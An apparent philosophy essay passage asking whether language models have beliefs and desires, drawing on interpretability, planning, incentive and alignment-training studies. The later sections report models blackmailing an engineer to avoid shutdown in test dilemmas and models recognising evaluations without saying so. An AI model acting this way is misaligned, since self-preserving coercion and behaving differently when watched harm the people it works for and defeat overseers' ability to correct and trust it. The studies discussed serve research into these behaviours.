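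In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss "language agents", programs that use a language model to observe, remember and plan. Their main example is a 2023 experiment in which Park and colleagues filled a simulated town called Smallville with such agents. Each agent has a written backstory that includes its goals. As the agent moves around the town, the program records events as sentences in a file called the memory stream. The language model scores these sentences for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day.

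One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them all, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their suggestions.

This agent looks Humean by design. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that it believes what the sentences in its memory stream state, and desires something if one of those sentences begins "You desire that". Someone could delete the sentence about the party without changing what the agent remembers about the town, or add a false memory without changing its goal.

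Oddly, though, under these criteria "You desire that there be a party" also counts as the agent's belief that it desires a party, because the sentence is in the memory stream. The same sentence is then both a belief about the agent and a desire for a party, much like the besires with two contents that Price and Little described. The agent also couldn't wrongly believe that it wanted a party, although people are sometimes wrong about what they want. A programmer could avoid this by keeping the goals in a separate file, but the file would have no effect until the language model read it.

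The model's training determines what it does with each sentence. If the file contained no desires, only the sentence "You ought to hold a party for your neighbours", a model trained on human writing would probably still plan a party. An anti-Humean could say that a belief had moved the agent, while a Humean could say that the model already desired to do what it ought to do. The program also prompts the model to generalise about the agent's values, so the model might derive a new sentence about what the agent cares about from a series of observations. Sinhababu's theory allows this only if the reasoning started from a desire, and the program doesn't enforce that rule.

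Sinhababu also expects desires to affect attention and pleasure. The Smallville agents use their goals to decide which new observations to attend to. It is more doubtful that they feel pleasure, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that if desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, systems without conscious experience have no desires.

### What the network represents

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list through many layers before predicting what comes next. The activations vary with the prompt, while the weights, which determine how each layer updates them, stay fixed once training ends.

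Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether a language model represents the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that it represents the world. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues then trained a smaller network, called a probe, to work out from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When they edited the model's representation of the board, its moves changed.

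The evidence about dispositions to act is inconclusive. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting some goal. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive.

So there is better evidence for something like belief in these networks than for something like desire. A Humean could credit Othello-GPT with a desire to make legal moves, but this "desire" would be a disposition of the same weights that compute the position of the pieces. By Butlin's standard, Othello-GPT isn't an agent, because it learned by predicting moves in finished games and its predictions had no effect on what came next. Chatbots may be different, since developers usually train them further by rewarding some of the responses they generate.

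### One degree of belief behind many answers

If a model has a belief, we should be able to use that belief to predict several kinds of behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this in three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each area had 500 cases, and Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about every case. Three questions were about how likely something was, and 13 required a decision, such as whether to vote to eliminate the player.

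They assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is:

logit(probability of yes) = α + β × logit(z)

Here logit(x) means ln(x / (1 − x)), and α and β are constants they estimated for each question. Together, the constants determine the threshold, which is the value of z above which "yes" is more likely than "no". β alone determines how sharply the answer changes at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1/3. If β is 5, the model will say yes 97 per cent of the time when z is 1/2, but only 3 per cent of the time when z is 1/5. If β is 0.5, the figures are 59 and 41 per cent, so the belief makes little difference to what the model does.

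Smolin and Wilder estimated z from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put roughly 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50 per cent. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. For the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive benefit of using all the other answers.

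Some of the questions also specified the stakes. A bet that wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if the chance that the player is the werewolf is above 1/3. If the bet wins 19 points instead of two, it is worth taking above 1/20. The strongest model tested changed its threshold roughly as the payoffs required. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to accept an equivalent choice that the prompt described differently.

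This is close to what a Humean would predict, since the same degree of belief leads to different choices when the goal changes. The experiment shows that capable models can combine their beliefs with whatever payoffs a user gives them. But because the goals came from the prompts, it doesn't show whether the models have any goals of their own besides following instructions.

A model's beliefs also don't depend only on its weights. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their probability judgements depended on which line of reasoning they had produced. So two copies of one model can form different beliefs about the same player.

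### Interfering with a plan

Researchers can look for goals that come less directly from the prompt by changing a model's activations while it writes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the next line with "rabbit", and representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the line ended with "a powerful habit".

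The model seems to behave like the thirsty walker, who kept looking for water after finding the stream dry. When one rhyming word was suppressed, the model used another. But "habit" was already active, so the model may have used it simply because the competing word was gone. Suppressing both words would be a better test. If the model then found a third rhyme, this would be stronger evidence of a goal that outlasts any particular means.

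In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if it represents a future word in a way that both causes that word to appear and shapes the text leading up to it. They studied models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Those that planned had features that represented a future word, such as "accountant", and caused the model to write "an" rather than "a" before it. Larger models did this better, but even they seldom planned far ahead when writing rhymes.

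A model can also contain information that would be useful for a plan without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that most of the models tested, some with as many as 70 billion parameters, had information about the coming rhyme at the line break but relied on the last word of the first line when writing the second. A probe at the line break would have found an apparent plan that played no part in the writing.

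It is unclear whether a word that a language model plans to write is more like a belief or a desire. The feature for "accountant" represents a word that will appear and helps make it appear. Millikan makes the same point about a woman who intends to catch the eight o'clock train. Her intention both gets her to the station and lets her know where she will be. The two roles are especially hard to separate in a language model because it writes by predicting text and then continuing from its own predictions.

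Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the philosopher Iwan Williams finds several similarities between these features and human intentions. The features can be about something abstract, can concern words at least ten tokens away (a token is a word or part of a word), and plausibly have the function of bringing those words about. But they don't involve the same kind of commitment, because a person who has settled on a plan usually stops considering the alternatives, whereas a rival word can continue to influence what the model writes. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves a second one open. For example, someone might take an early train so that she can still catch a bus if the train is cancelled.

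They also doubt that internal evidence alone can show which kind of state a model is in. Suppose a hiker doesn't know whether a bridge has been washed away. She may plan her route as if it has, because a mistake would be dangerous, without believing that it has. Philosophers call this acceptance. Even if we used a probe to find a representation of the missing bridge and show that it guided her route, we would not know whether she believed the bridge was gone or only accepted it. To find out, we would have to change the stakes. If a mistake became harmless, she might stop planning around the missing bridge, but a belief that it was gone would not disappear for that reason.

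Friedman and Duede are right that we need to know how a state affects behaviour in different situations before we call it a belief or a desire. But behaviour alone isn't enough, because a model that plans a rhyme in advance may write exactly the same couplet as one that keeps looking back at the previous line.

Experimenters have changed belief-like states as well as planned words. Friedman and Duede mention work by Marks and Tegmark, who found a direction in the activations of large models that separates true statements from false ones. By intervening on that direction, they could change whether a model treated a statement as true. To test whether belief-like states and goals are separable, researchers would need to change both in the same model. They might first alter the model's representation of which command deletes a file, and check that it still has the goal of deleting the file. They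 could then alter the goal and check that the representation stays the same. If every change to one kind of state also disturbed the other, the Humean picture would be a poor description of that network.

### Preferences offered as prizes

When researchers ask language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, the choices usually fit a consistent ranking. Some of these rankings are disturbing. For example, models have ranked the lives of people from sub-Saharan Africa well above those of people from Western Europe. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly.

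Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The models chose between outcomes, which were either government policies or saving a given number of animals, people of some nationality or followers of some religion. From a sample of each model's choices, Zhou and Ackerman could predict its other choices with about 94 per cent accuracy.

The models then did four kinds of writing: persuasive essays, grant proposal summaries, reports on the causes of technical incidents, and Chinese-to-English translations. The prompt presented each task as a competition with a prize. In one example, a model had to argue that cities should replace street parking with bike lanes, and the sponsor would pay to save 60 giant pandas if its essay won. Each model did the same task once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom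 third. Three other language models, which were not told about the prizes, judged which piece was better.

The pieces written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, and none of the seven models reliably did better on any of the four tasks. These pieces should have won more often if the rankings were desires that moved the models to make an effort.

Zhou and Ackerman made three other comparisons to test whether the models could vary the quality of their work at all. In one, they urged the models in some prompts to use "the maximum care and effort". In another, they called the models either "world-class" writers or only "skilled" ones. In the third, they compared a harmful prize, such as funding for research on biological weapons, with no prize. A post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, also reports how many of 59 text features, such as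 length and vocabulary, moved in the direction the judges favoured.

| What the prompt added | How often that version won | Features that moved the way judges favoured |
|---|---|---|
| An exhortation to try hard | 76.8% | 88.1% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 66.1% |
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 40.7% |

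The exhortation helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had not already been doing their best. Larger gaps between the prizes did not reliably change the quality of the essays, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not improve it. Letting the models reason before writing did not help either.

A Humean could say that the rankings are beliefs about which outcomes are better, without any accompanying desire, like the moral beliefs of someone who no longer cares. This view is a problem for anyone who thinks that beliefs about value always motivate, but not for Gregory, who allows that desires sometimes fail to motivate.

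It is less clear that the exhortation *motivated* the models. Essays written after it were about 17 words longer and used more rare words. But "Produce the strongest essay you are capable of" is an instruction about what kind of text to write, while a promise to save pandas is not. A system that only followed instructions, with no desires about anything else, would produce the same pattern. The effect of the exhortation shows that the essays could be improved, but not that the models have a motive that the prizes didn't engage.

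The rankings may also affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effect on their task performance. Likewise, a person can vote according to her values but translate a text no better when someone offers to donate to her favourite charity.

### Reports of motivation

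Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, reach a more positive conclusion. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the question, and were higher for explaining computer code than for counting to a billion. When the models later had to choose one of two tasks to do, they tended to choose the one they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated positively with overall performance, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41.

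The post about the prize experiment responds that such a rating may be a prediction of how well the model will do. This would explain both the correlation and many of the choices, because no model can count to a billion in a single response. The prize experiment avoids the problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

Nahum and colleagues changed the prompts while keeping the task the same. One version promised a reward of $1,000, and another said that there was "no point in trying hard". The promise raised the models' ratings and made them more likely to choose the task. But prompts meant to increase motivation had mixed effects on the quality of the work, while discouraging ones made it consistently worse. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because in both, telling models how hard to try affected their work more reliably than offering them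 something did.

### If the model thinks the prize is fake

One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. If so, a model might want to save the pandas but not believe that a better essay would save any. The prizes would then have failed because the model lacked the belief, not the desire.

The post replies that harmful prizes did affect the writing, although they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. The second point is weak. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates a model's activations into sentences, and reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed that it was being tested but did not say so. Claude was not one of the seven models in the prize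 experiment, but its behaviour shows that a model's silence is poor evidence that it believes the scenario.

The point about harmful prizes is better but not conclusive, because developers train models to avoid helping with biological weapons, and this training might affect their writing even when a request is obviously fictional. A more direct test would be to find the models' representation of being tested, suppress it, and offer the prizes again. If the models then wrote better essays for the outcomes they preferred, they already had the desires before the suppression.

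### Teaching a model why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about whether learning reasons can change what a language model does. Anthropic had earlier tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of training models not to take such actions.

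Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In a different set of examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. A small amount of training on these examples matched the effect of about 28 times as much training on the AI's own temptations, and it improved the model's behaviour more in a separate, broader assessment.

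They also trained models on documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behaved well. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the documents weren't about blackmail. Models that could recall more of the constitution tended to blackmail less.

An anti-Humean can say that these models learned what they had reason to do, and that this led them to act differently even in situations unlike those in their training. Training on examples of good behaviour without the reasons had much less effect. This explanation would be similar to May's account of how Roberta came to want to help.

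A Humean has at least two replies. Training changes a network's weights directly, so it may have produced new desires without any reasoning from beliefs. Sinhababu's theory allows for this, just as it allows that a blow on the head could change someone's desires. Alternatively, the models may already have had something like a desire to act as Claude would, and learned from the documents how Claude acts. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had another name, which fits this explanation. They also think that documents are better than conversations at teaching knowledge, and on the Humean view a model with such a desire would need only new knowledge to change how it acts.

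We could test the second reply by training a model on the same documents and then giving it another name. If it behaved no better under that name than it did before the training, the documents had probably improved its behavior through a disposition to act as Claude. If it behaved as well as it did under the name Claude, it would be more plausible that the model had learned reasons that applied to any AI.

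It is also uncertain whether the reasons made the difference. The better examples included more ethical reasoning, but Claude had also rewritten many of the responses to fit the constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, which may have improved more than the reasons, the rate of misbehaviour after training on advice was 19 per cent. A low rate of misbehaviour may also only mean that a model recognises the test. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it had recognised them as tests.

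Other researchers have had less success with similar training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs made it behave worse in closely related situations, but that the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", since attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

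Narrow training effects are awkward for the anti-Humean reading, because a belief about what one ought to do should apply in every situation it covers. The anti-Humean can reply that the training didn't produce the belief and only taught the model what to say in certain conversations. To avoid assuming what she wants to prove, she would need evidence besides the bad behaviour that the belief is missing. She could ask the model, in a new situation, whether blackmail would be wrong and why. If the model explained this well and then blackmailed someone, the Humean would have the better explanation.

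### Intelligence and goals

If beliefs about reasons can change what a system does, a sufficiently intelligent system might come to behave well just by discovering what is right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this possibility in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* and argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He noted that the Humean theory supports this claim but isn't needed for it. Even if beliefs can motivate, a system might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or it might work so differently from us that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom is right that any of these possibilities would be enough, because his claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. His claim doesn't settle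 whether training on reasons makes good behaviour more likely, and Kutasov's results could bear on that question even if Bostrom is right.
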